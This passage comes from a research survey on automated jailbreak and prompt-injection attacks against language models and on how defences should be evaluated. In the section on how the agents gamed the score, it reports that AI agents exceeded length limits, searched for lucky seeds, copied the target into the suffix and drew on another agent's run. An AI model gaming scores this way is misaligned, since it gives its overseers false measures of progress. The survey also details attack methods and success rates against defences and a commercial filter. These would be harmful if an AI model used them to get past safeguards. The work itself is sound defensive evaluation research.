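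The agents relied heavily on the library. Claude's best development loss was 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access, compared with 0.12 with the full library. For GPT-5.5, the losses were 6.03 and 1.06.

Most progress came from combining existing methods and adjusting their settings. Version 82, for example, combines a method that searches over mixtures of tokens and gradually narrows each mixture to a single token with one that scales down part of the gradient as it passes through the model. A separate run with another model, Kimi K2.6, produced the same combination. The few new ideas were mainly ways to continue when a search stops improving, such as changing some tokens of the best suffix at random and searching again from there.

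### How the agents gamed the score

In the first run against the filter, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and began to exploit the scoring. It lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for random seeds that happened to score well and started each run from the best suffix of the previous one. The development loss fell to 0.03, but the held-out results did not improve. Reusing earlier suffixes is a fair tactic for a real attacker, but here it let Claude get around the compute limit that made the methods comparable.

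GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in the random-token task. The suffix was longer than the target, so the agent copied the target into the starting suffix. This version had a loss of 0.04 on held-out targets, the lowest of any agent's method, because the trick works for any target. The problem became clear only on a different task, attacking Meta-SecAlign, where this version did worse than the best tuned baseline. Testing on held-out targets is therefore not always enough to show that an automated attack has really improved.

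In another run, GPT-5.5 looked at the solutions from a Claude run on the same machines and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped GPT-5.5's run and restarted it from an earlier point, so the process still needed some supervision.

### Testing a new defence with an agent

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same method to attack their own prompt-injection defence, which learns to limit how much parts of the model attend to untrusted text. The agent could read the weights, the defence and the gradients. It could not change the development cases, suffix length, target, compute budget or success test, which prevented most of the tricks described above. The team used the final test cases only once, after choosing an attack.

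The agent wrote 50 versions. The one with the lowest loss made the model carry out none of the six hidden instructions used for development, while a version with a higher loss succeeded on three. Shilov and colleagues chose the latter. They also converted every suffix to text and back before testing it.

On 100 cases from InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark, the starting attack from *Claudini* succeeded on 31% against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B model and 2% against the defended one. At the same maximum budget, the agent's version reached 95% against the undefended model and 90% against the defended one. A test using only the starting attack would have made the defence look nearly perfect. Because the agent's version also did much better against the undefended model, part of its improvement against the defended one must come from a better search in general.

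Reaching 50% success took about three times as much computation with the defence as without it. This supports a claim that the defence slows attackers down, but not that it stops them.

### Training a model to write the prompts

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* takes a different approach, called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). Its design follows from six properties that a good automated attack should have:

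- **Access:** it needs only the target's text answers.
- **Efficiency:** the total cost is low, including training, sampling and judging.
- **Transferability:** it works on requests and models that it didn't train on.
- **Harmfulness:** it keeps improving with more computation, and the answers are seriously harmful instead of just past the point of refusal.
- **Applicability:** it needs little manual work and few queries, since an operator may notice and block a heavy user.
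- **Adaptability:** it adjusts to feedback from the target, even if the defence includes filters without gradients.

*PIPETTE* (2026) points out that machine-learning researchers use "adaptive" for attackers who know the defence, while security researchers use it for attackers who refine their attempts through repeated contact with the target. IHO is adaptive in the second sense. It can train against a defence without a description of how that defence works.

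The attacker is a version of LLaDA-8B, the diffusion model that DAT also uses. Training runs for six cycles:

1. The attacker writes 15,360 prompts of 32 tokens each for 60 harmful requests, or about 256 per request.
2. The target answers them, and StrongREJECT scores the answers.
3. For each request, the program pairs the best 3% or so of the prompts with the worst. A prompt in the first group must score at least 0.35.
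4. The attacker trains on these pairs, and the next cycle uses the improved attacker.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has this loss for each pair:

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(p⁺)/π_old(p⁺)) − log(π(p⁻)/π_old(p⁻)) ] )

Here p⁺ is the better prompt and p⁻ the worse one, π is the probability the attacker assigns to a prompt, and π_old is its value before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training can move the attacker from its starting point. At the start, both ratios π/π_old are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the better prompt four times as likely and the worse one half as likely, the bracket is log 8, or 2.08, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.59. The gradient passes only through the attacker, so the target can be any system that returns text.

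### When a text-only attack beats a gradient attack

The tests used JailbreakBench requests and allowed up to 512 answers per request. An attack counted as successful only if StrongREJECT scored an answer above 0.8. Jailbreak-R1 is an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. Inpainting is the diffusion attack that IHO starts from, without IHO's training. The last column covers 40 requests that IHO did not train on.

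| Target | GCG | Jailbreak-R1 | Inpainting | IHO | IHO, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 92% | 68% | 87% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 72% | 58% | 73% | 80% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 13% | 32% | 62% | 72% |
| Circuit breakers and a filter | – | 7% | 13% | 35% | 57% |
| LAT | 10% | 22% | 17% | 55% | 45% |
| CAT | 2% | 42% | 12% | 57% | 53% |

The gradient attack, GCG, did far worse than IHO on all three defended models without a filter, even though more access should never make the best attack weaker. An evaluator who relied on GCG would have measured 100% robustness for circuit breakers, when it was at most 38% on the same requests.

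A result like this is a warning sign that either the defence has obfuscated the gradients or the white-box test is weak for some other reason, such as a poor loss or search. A smaller budget for the white-box attack is unlikely to explain it. Beyer and colleagues estimate that 500 GCG steps take as much computation as generating about 46,000 answers. IHO used about 1,500 answers per request in training and another 512 in the test, plus the computation needed to train the attacker.

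Circuit breakers seem to leave gradients usable, because Schwinn and Geisler's embedding-space attack and GCG with the REINFORCE objective both followed them with more success than standard GCG. GCG's weaknesses therefore seem to be its fixed target reply and its search over real tokens.

For LAT and CAT, the cause is less clear. GCG keeps the original request and adds a suffix, while IHO can write a completely different prompt. A model could resist nearly every suffix and still answer a reworded request, as R2D2 did in the *MixAT* tests. GCG's 2% on CAT might be roughly right for suffixes but weak evidence about other prompts. An evaluator could test this by letting a gradient attack change the whole prompt.

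An attacker that can rewrite the request may ask for something milder. When the researchers trained PAIR's attacking model in the same way against circuit breakers, the average harm score rose but the share of answers scoring above 0.8 fell. They suspect the attacker had learned to ask less harmful questions that more often got answers with some harmful content.

### A commercial service

The researchers also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a reasoning model that its developer offers through an online service with an undisclosed content filter. They counted blocked requests as failures and allowed each attack 128 attempts per request.

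| Attack on GLM-5.3-Flash | ASR |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-R1 | 22.5% |
| Inpainting | 27.5% |
| IHO trained on GLM-5.3-Flash | 85.0% |
| IHO trained on Qwen2.5 32B | 92.5% |

The attacker trained on a different model did slightly better than the one trained on the target. If the test used the 40 held-out requests, as the percentages suggest, the gap is only three requests. The researchers attribute it to Qwen2.5 giving harmful answers more often at the start, so the attacker has more successes to learn from. Transfer usually worked best between models of similar robustness, and attackers trained on weak models did poorly against strong ones.

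Shilov and colleagues found a similar effect with RL-Hammer, an attack that trains a language model by reinforcement learning. When they tested attackers against their defence on GPT-OSS-20B, one trained on that defence succeeded in 3% of cases and one trained on the weaker SecAlign defence succeeded in 10%. The first attacker had succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had little to learn from. Training an attacker against a strong defence can thus make the defence look better than it is. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another prompt-injection defence, reports that its trained attacker received no useful signal at all, and does not count the attacker's failure as evidence of robustness.

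Testing a hosted service also depends on whether the operator allows it. OpenAI suspended the IHO team's account during early experiments, even though the team had research access for this kind of testing.

### Does IHO exploit its judge?

IHO trains on StrongREJECT's scores, and the main results use the same judge. To check for false positives, one of the researchers labelled up to 100 flagged answers for each combination of attack and target, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The team then applied the precision correction described in the previous section. IHO's success rates fell, especially on circuit breakers, but stayed clearly above inpainting's. Because only one person labelled the answers, it is unknown how often another annotator would have disagreed.

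The largest error was for the inpainting baseline, not IHO. Inpainting's success rate against circuit breakers was 36.7% according to StrongREJECT and 11.7% according to the human labels, so the judge's figure was 213% too high. This case needed no statistical correction because the annotator read all 65 of inpainting's flagged answers.

A second judge gives a less favourable picture of IHO's gain. On the new requests, these are the success rates against the defended models:

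| Target | Inpainting, StrongREJECT | IHO, StrongREJECT | Inpainting, HarmBench | IHO, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 25% | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| LAT | 23% | 45% | 33% | 53% |
| CAT | 23% | 53% | 28% | 53% |

On LAT and CAT, IHO's lead is about as large with the HarmBench classifier as with StrongREJECT. On circuit breakers, it falls from 47 percentage points with StrongREJECT to 10 with the HarmBench classifier. Some of the larger lead may come from IHO learning what StrongREJECT scores highly. But the HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and may have counted too many of the inpainting answers as harmful.

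### Should automated attacks become the standard test?

*Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least withstand attacks designed by agents. The developers of IHO hope that it can become a standard test, as AutoAttack is for image classifiers. Both would be stronger tests than the fixed attacks in many defence papers, and a defence that fails either test has a real weakness. Passing is harder to interpret, and would be even harder to interpret if developers started designing their defences around the test.

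R2D2 resisted the attack it trained on but not others, which shows how this could happen. A good result for DAT against IHO would be as hard to interpret as its result against inpainting, since both attacks use the kind of model that generated DAT's training prompts. Retraining IHO against each defence reduces the problem, because the attacker can learn to generate different prompts, but a developer could include that retraining in the defence's training loop.

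When an agent designs a new attack for each test, the test is harder to prepare for than a fixed attack. It is also harder to standardise, because the result depends on the agent, its budget and its library. In the *Claudini* tests, the best method from one agent, GLM-5.1, did worse than the best automatically tuned baseline. A developer could therefore report that a defence survived an agent's attack when the agent was just weak. The report would be stronger evidence if the same agent, with the same budget, had broken comparable defences.

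Other projects give the AI system more freedom during the attack. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites the whole program that generates jailbreak prompts, using detailed feedback from three judges. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps updating the attacking model's weights while the model works on each request.

The *Claudini* agents improved the search, but people had already chosen the loss to minimise. That choice can matter more than the search. Against JBShield, for example, the largest gain came from lowering one detector score instead of both, and an agent with a fixed loss could not have made that change. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that each defence needs its own analysis, and agents can do this only partly. *Claudini* cites a 2025 benchmark in which agents tried to break defences for image classifiers. The best agents broke 75% of the defences written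 as exercises, but only 21% of those from real research.

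## Rules for evaluating a defence and how far papers follow them

Many defences in the earlier sections looked strong only because their developers had tested them with weak attacks. Researchers have proposed rules to prevent this, first for image classifiers and later for language models. The 2026 defence papers examined below follow only some of these rules.

### A claim that someone could refute

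Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The claim "our defence resists GCG" specifies none of these. A testable claim would be, for example, that an attacker will get harmful answers to fewer than 5% of HarmBench requests if they can read the weights and the filter but can type only into the user's message, and use at most 10^18 arithmetic operations per request. Other researchers can then test the defence within those limits, which leaves less room to argue about whether they broke it.

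They see no justification for studying a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who doesn't know that the defence exists. Carlini and Wagner once used such attackers to show that some defences failed even against them, but later regretted not making that purpose clear and discouraged others from citing the work to justify such tests.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest simpler, clearer goals, because a jailbreak test combines two questions, whether the search found a good prompt and whether the answer was harmful. To separate them, a test could use a narrow target that is easy to detect, such as getting the model to use slurs, or a model trained to withhold a key unless it receives a secret trigger. The second option guarantees that a working input exists, so an attack that finds none has failed. Jailbreak tests on real tokens normally lack this guarantee.

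They also give the main objection to their proposal, which is that people, rather than automated attacks, discovered the polite and past-tense rewordings that get past many models. Simple targets are therefore a good way to compare search methods, but claims about jailbreaks still need to be tested on harmful requests.

### Attacking the whole system until the attack stops improving

Carlini and colleagues ask developers to finish the defence and then try as hard as they can to show that it doesn't work. Running existing attacks with default settings isn't enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defences. For a language model, the system under attack includes every filter and any added text. The final test has to give the model the same tokens as the attack's search did.

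Carlini and colleagues turned their advice into a checklist. A version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), a paper on adversarial training for image classifiers, answers it item by item. Among other things, the list asks researchers to:

- state a precise threat model and report accuracy without an attack
- use adaptive attacks, and confirm that they do better than black-box attacks and brute-force search
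- apply several different kinds of attack, not only those used in training
- verify that the attacks have converged

The paper's answers show how easily a checklist becomes a formality. In the entry for adaptive attacks, it lists two general-purpose attacks alongside the one built for its own model. Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen defences, although nearly all of the papers proposing them had included adaptive attacks. Designing a better attack for each defence takes work, which is one reason to use agent-designed attacks as a minimum test, as *Claudini* proposes.

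To check convergence, an evaluator can plot the success rate against the number of steps and then extend the search. If success is still rising at the end, the result depends on the step limit as much as on the defence. Schwinn and colleagues cite a related check from image research, where an attack given more computation should do consistently better. If it doesn't, something is probably wrong with the attack.

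### Counting what the attacker spends

Beyer and colleagues' AdversariaLLM toolbox records an attack's effort in queries, elapsed time and floating-point operations (FLOPs). The ranking of attacks can change with the measure used.

In the toolbox, a query is one forward pass (one run of the network). The operator of a chat service would count a message and its answer as one query, although the model needs about one pass for each token of the answer. Figures in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) show how much this difference matters when comparing two attacks, GCG and PAIR. GCG's 256,000 candidates take one pass each. PAIR needs up to 60 answers from the target and 60 from the attacking model, which at 500 tokens each makes 60,000 passes. GCG therefore tries over 4,000 times as many prompts on the target as PAIR, but makes only about four times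 as many passes.

Passes don't all cost the same either. A GCG pass reads a whole prompt, while a pass during generation usually adds one token to work that the program has already stored. FLOPs account for this. A common rule of thumb is two FLOPs per parameter for each token processed. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens per candidate, a full GCG run takes:

2 × (8 × 10^9) × 100 × 256,000 ≈ 4 × 10^17 FLOPs

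Time is the easiest measure to understand but depends on the hardware and on how many prompts run in parallel.

The toolbox also records the compute used to find a prompt separately from the compute used to sample answers to it. GCG uses nearly all of its compute on the search, while best-of-N uses nearly all of it on sampling. A single total would hide this difference, which matters because an attacker can search once and share the resulting prompt, while an operator can notice heavy sampling.

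Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, fix the number of queries to the target and count a request as broken if any of them succeeds:

ASR = (1/|D|) · Σ max I(d, n, v), with the maximum over n and v

Here D is the set of requests, v is the version of the attack and n is the attempt. I is 1 if the judge counts the answer to request d as harmful, and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 15, an attack with three versions gets five attempts for each. The success rates for plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, show why the budget belongs next to the result:

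| Target | 5 queries | 15 queries | 36 queries | 80 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% |

The budget doesn't include the search for a prompt on another model, so it measures how visible an attack is to the operator rather than the total effort the attack takes.

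### A limit on how unnatural a prompt may be

As a substitute for the pixel limit in image research, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, an earlier version of the n-gram paper mentioned in the section on controlled experiments, propose a limit on how rare a prompt's word combinations may be. They counted neighbouring pairs of tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens, including web pages, books and code. The probability of a token given the one before it is:

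P(b | a) = (number of times a is followed by b) / (number of times a occurs)

They add one to every pair's count, so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. Each stretch of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is:

PPL = (Π 1/P)^(1/7), multiplying over the seven pairs

A prompt is allowed only if every stretch of it has a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of natural text passes. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 100 and a bizarre one 1 in a billion. A stretch of seven pairs passes if two are bizarre, with a perplexity of 10,000, but fails if three are, with a perplexity of 100,000.

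The attacker may use the model's weights to construct the prompt but must submit it as a chat message, without changing the template, removing the system prompt or writing the start of the answer. The total budget is 10^19 FLOPs, enough for about 24 of the GCG runs calculated above.

The limit comes from a table of counts, so it is the same for every target model, and anyone can see which pair made a prompt fail. Neither is true of perplexity computed by a language model. Attacks need more computation to stay within the limit. In one example on Llama 2, a random search needed 60 times as much, but still used less than a thousandth of the budget. Attacks that optimise tokens remained more successful under the limit than those in which a language model writes the prompt.

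The limit makes comparisons fairer, but real attackers have no reason to respect it unless the operator runs a filter that enforces it. Tests that stay within the limit don't show how well a defence handles more unusual prompts.

### Publishing enough for others to repeat the attack

White-box testing became normal in image research because researchers released their defended models. Schwinn and colleagues expect outsiders to re-test language-model defences less often, since the models cost more to run and the attacks take more work. The original evaluation and the code therefore matter more. Schwinn and colleagues want reviewers to discourage attacks that have no open implementation.

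Code also reveals settings that papers leave out. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B in several ways that a careful researcher might choose. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one. Changing only the chat template raised the success rate from 77% to 85%. Storing the weights in a more compressed number format lowered it from 77% to 71%. (The paper's text gives a drop of 14%, but the two runs it compares also used different templates.) Differences of this size could easily be mistaken for the effect of a defence.

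### Enough requests, including harmless ones

Beyer and colleagues also object to small test sets. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Some papers use only 40 or 50 requests. If one defence fails on 5 of 50 requests and another on 10 of 50, the intervals are about 3% to 22% and 10% to 34%, so their ranking may be due to chance. Beyer and colleagues recommend using a small fixed subset for development and the full benchmark for the main results, with no overlap between training and test requests.

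Measuring over-refusal takes less computation than running attacks, because each harmless request needs only one answer. It is also essential, because a defence that makes the model refuse nearly everything can look excellent when tested only on attacks. In a comparison in *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026), ordinary safety fine-tuning on 30 examples made Llama 3.1 reject 98.7% of attack prompts, but it also made the model refuse 98.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest and reduced its MMLU score to the level of guessing.

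The harmless requests have to be clearly harmless. Beyer and colleagues prefer questions like how to stab a balloon so that it pops. They criticise larger collections for including requests that a developer may reasonably want a model to refuse, such as one for a realistic phishing email "to understand the warning signs".

### What the benchmark suites standardise

HarmBench provides a shared set of harmful requests, a collection of attacks and a judge. JailbreakBench has a smaller set of 100 requests with its own scoring method, and it records the settings needed to rerun an attack. AdversariaLLM includes the requests from both and adds 1,250 harmless prompts for measuring over-refusal. It also offers twelve attacks and thirteen judges, tracks the attacker's budget and can sample many answers per prompt. According to the AdversariaLLM paper, HarmBench does not measure over-refusal, track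 budgets or evaluate repeated samples.

AdversariaLLM focuses on open-weight models and assumes that a defence is part of the model, so it doesn't directly support separate defence layers such as SmoothLLM. Boreiko and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for leaving out adaptive attacks. A suite can make results comparable, but evaluators still have to design the attack for a new defence.

### Six defence papers from 2026

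AttentionSwitch leaves the model's weights unchanged and strengthens or weakens the outputs of about 20% of its attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different tokens. Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR directly on the defended models, using 235 requests. They also tested ready-made attack prompts on models trained in the same way. The table gives the share of attacks that each model rejected.

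| Model | GCG: no defence | GCG: ready-made | GCG: adaptive | PAIR: no defence | PAIR: ready-made | PAIR: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 71.5% | 98.3% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 58.3% | 92.8% | 71.5% | 37.9% | 84.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 35.3% | 94.5% | 87.7% | 30.2% | 89.4% | 75.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71.9% | 95.3% | 90.2% | 47.2% | 99.2% | 92.3% |
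| Gemma 3 27B | 91.5% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 57.9% | 97.4% | 89.4% |

The defence helped in every case, but adapting the attacks removed much of the benefit on some models. On Llama 3.1, adaptive GCG did no better than ready-made prompts, which suggests a weak search. GCG also succeeded on only 9% of requests against the undefended Llama 3.1, while Beyer and colleagues reached at least 71% on the same model with a system prompt. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Beyer and colleagues counted a request as broken if the prompt from any step worked. Still, the 98.3% is weak evidence of robustness, and the paper gives no budget for either attack.

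Obidov and colleagues tested two other 2026 defences, ASGuard and DDPO, against the same adaptive attacks. The average rejection rate was 65.7% for ASGuard and 79.5% for DDPO, compared with 85.2% for AttentionSwitch and 59.2% without a defence. They trained each defence on only 30 examples, so the low figure for ASGuard doesn't refute its developers' claims.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, present a filter that screens messages before the model answers. It asks a guard model to grade each message from 0 to 100 twice, once for how malicious it is and once for how benign. It then averages the possible grades, weighted by the probabilities the guard gives them. With the default settings, it blocks a message if:

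½ · s_malicious + ½ · (100 − s_benign) > 50

This is the same as blocking whenever s_malicious is greater than s_benign. GCG ran for 500 steps against the chat model alone, so its 0% success rate with the filter in place is weak evidence about an attacker who knows about the filter. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the filter itself, using a random search for suffixes that would make the guard answer "0". This attack also had a 0% success rate.

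That target doesn't quite match the rule, because a 0 means "harmless" in the first grading and "dangerous" in the second. If a suffix lowers the two scores from 80 and 10 to 5 and 3, the filter still blocks the message. A better loss would be s_malicious − s_benign, and an attacker with the guard's weights could also use gradients to lower it. SelfGrader's resistance to such an attack is untested. Three attacks that use feedback from the system succeeded on about 2.7% of requests on average, compared with 51.3% without a defence.

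*CASCADE* tests combinations of existing defences rather than a new one. Luo and Han limit the attacker to single messages without access to the model, and use white-box attacks only as a source of prompts to copy. They argue that techniques that work in this setting also work in less restricted ones. That is true of attacks, but a defence that stops a restricted attacker may fail against a stronger one.

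The table also includes three papers from earlier sections: Derya and Sunar's paper on RTV, Hu and colleagues' paper on DAT, and Shilov and colleagues' *Heads of Security*, which is about prompt injection.

| Paper and defence | Attacks on the defended system | Access | Budget | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obidov and colleagues: AttentionSwitch | GCG and PAIR | Weights for GCG, text for PAIR | Not stated | 85% rejected on average |
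| Zhang and colleagues: SelfGrader | Random search on the guard; three attacks with feedback | Guard's token scores; system's responses | 200 queries for one attack | 0% success; about 2.7% on average |
| Luo and Han: combinations | Copied prompts, templates and model-written prompts | Text only | 5 to 80 queries | Some combinations much safer at little cost |
| Derya and Sunar: RTV | Two attacks with a loss written for RTV | Full | 515 steps on average for the better attack | 7% success |
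| Hu and colleagues: DAT | GCG and four other general attacks | Weights for GCG | About 1,000 tries for three of the attacks | 36% and 18% broken by any attack |
| Shilov and colleagues: attention limits | Attack developed by an agent | Full | Same FLOP limit with and without the defence | 90% success |

Only RTV and *Heads of Security* used white-box attacks written for the defence being tested. The others mostly reran general attacks or used feedback from the system. All six papers measured some effect on ordinary use, so the rule to measure this seems easier to follow than the rules on adaptive attacks and budgets. Six papers are too few to show how well the field as a whole follows these rules.

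### Testing closed models

Only the developer of a closed model, and anyone it gives the weights or gradients to, can run a white-box test on that model. Other people can send it prompts, including ones optimised on an open model.

A successful prompt from an outsider shows that the version tested that day had a weakness, whatever the cause. A failed prompt is much harder to interpret. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of suffixes that worked on several commercial models in 2023. Some of those models later resisted them, but nobody outside the companies could tell whether the models had become more robust or the companies had added a filter.

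Luo and Han's results show that testing with copied prompts can make a model look more robust than it is. Against Claude Sonnet 4, prompts from GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with 15 queries, compared with 5% for plain requests. A template that disguises the request succeeded on 60% with 36 queries. An outsider who tried only the GCG prompts might have reported 98% robustness, even though the template needed no special access to the model.

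Schwinn and colleagues propose that companies give researchers access to fixed versions of their models for a guaranteed period and tell researchers more about the safety measures around those models. Fixed versions would make results repeatable, and the extra information would help outsiders design adaptive attacks. Researchers would still lack gradients, so a failed attack would not show whether the model could withstand a white-box attack.
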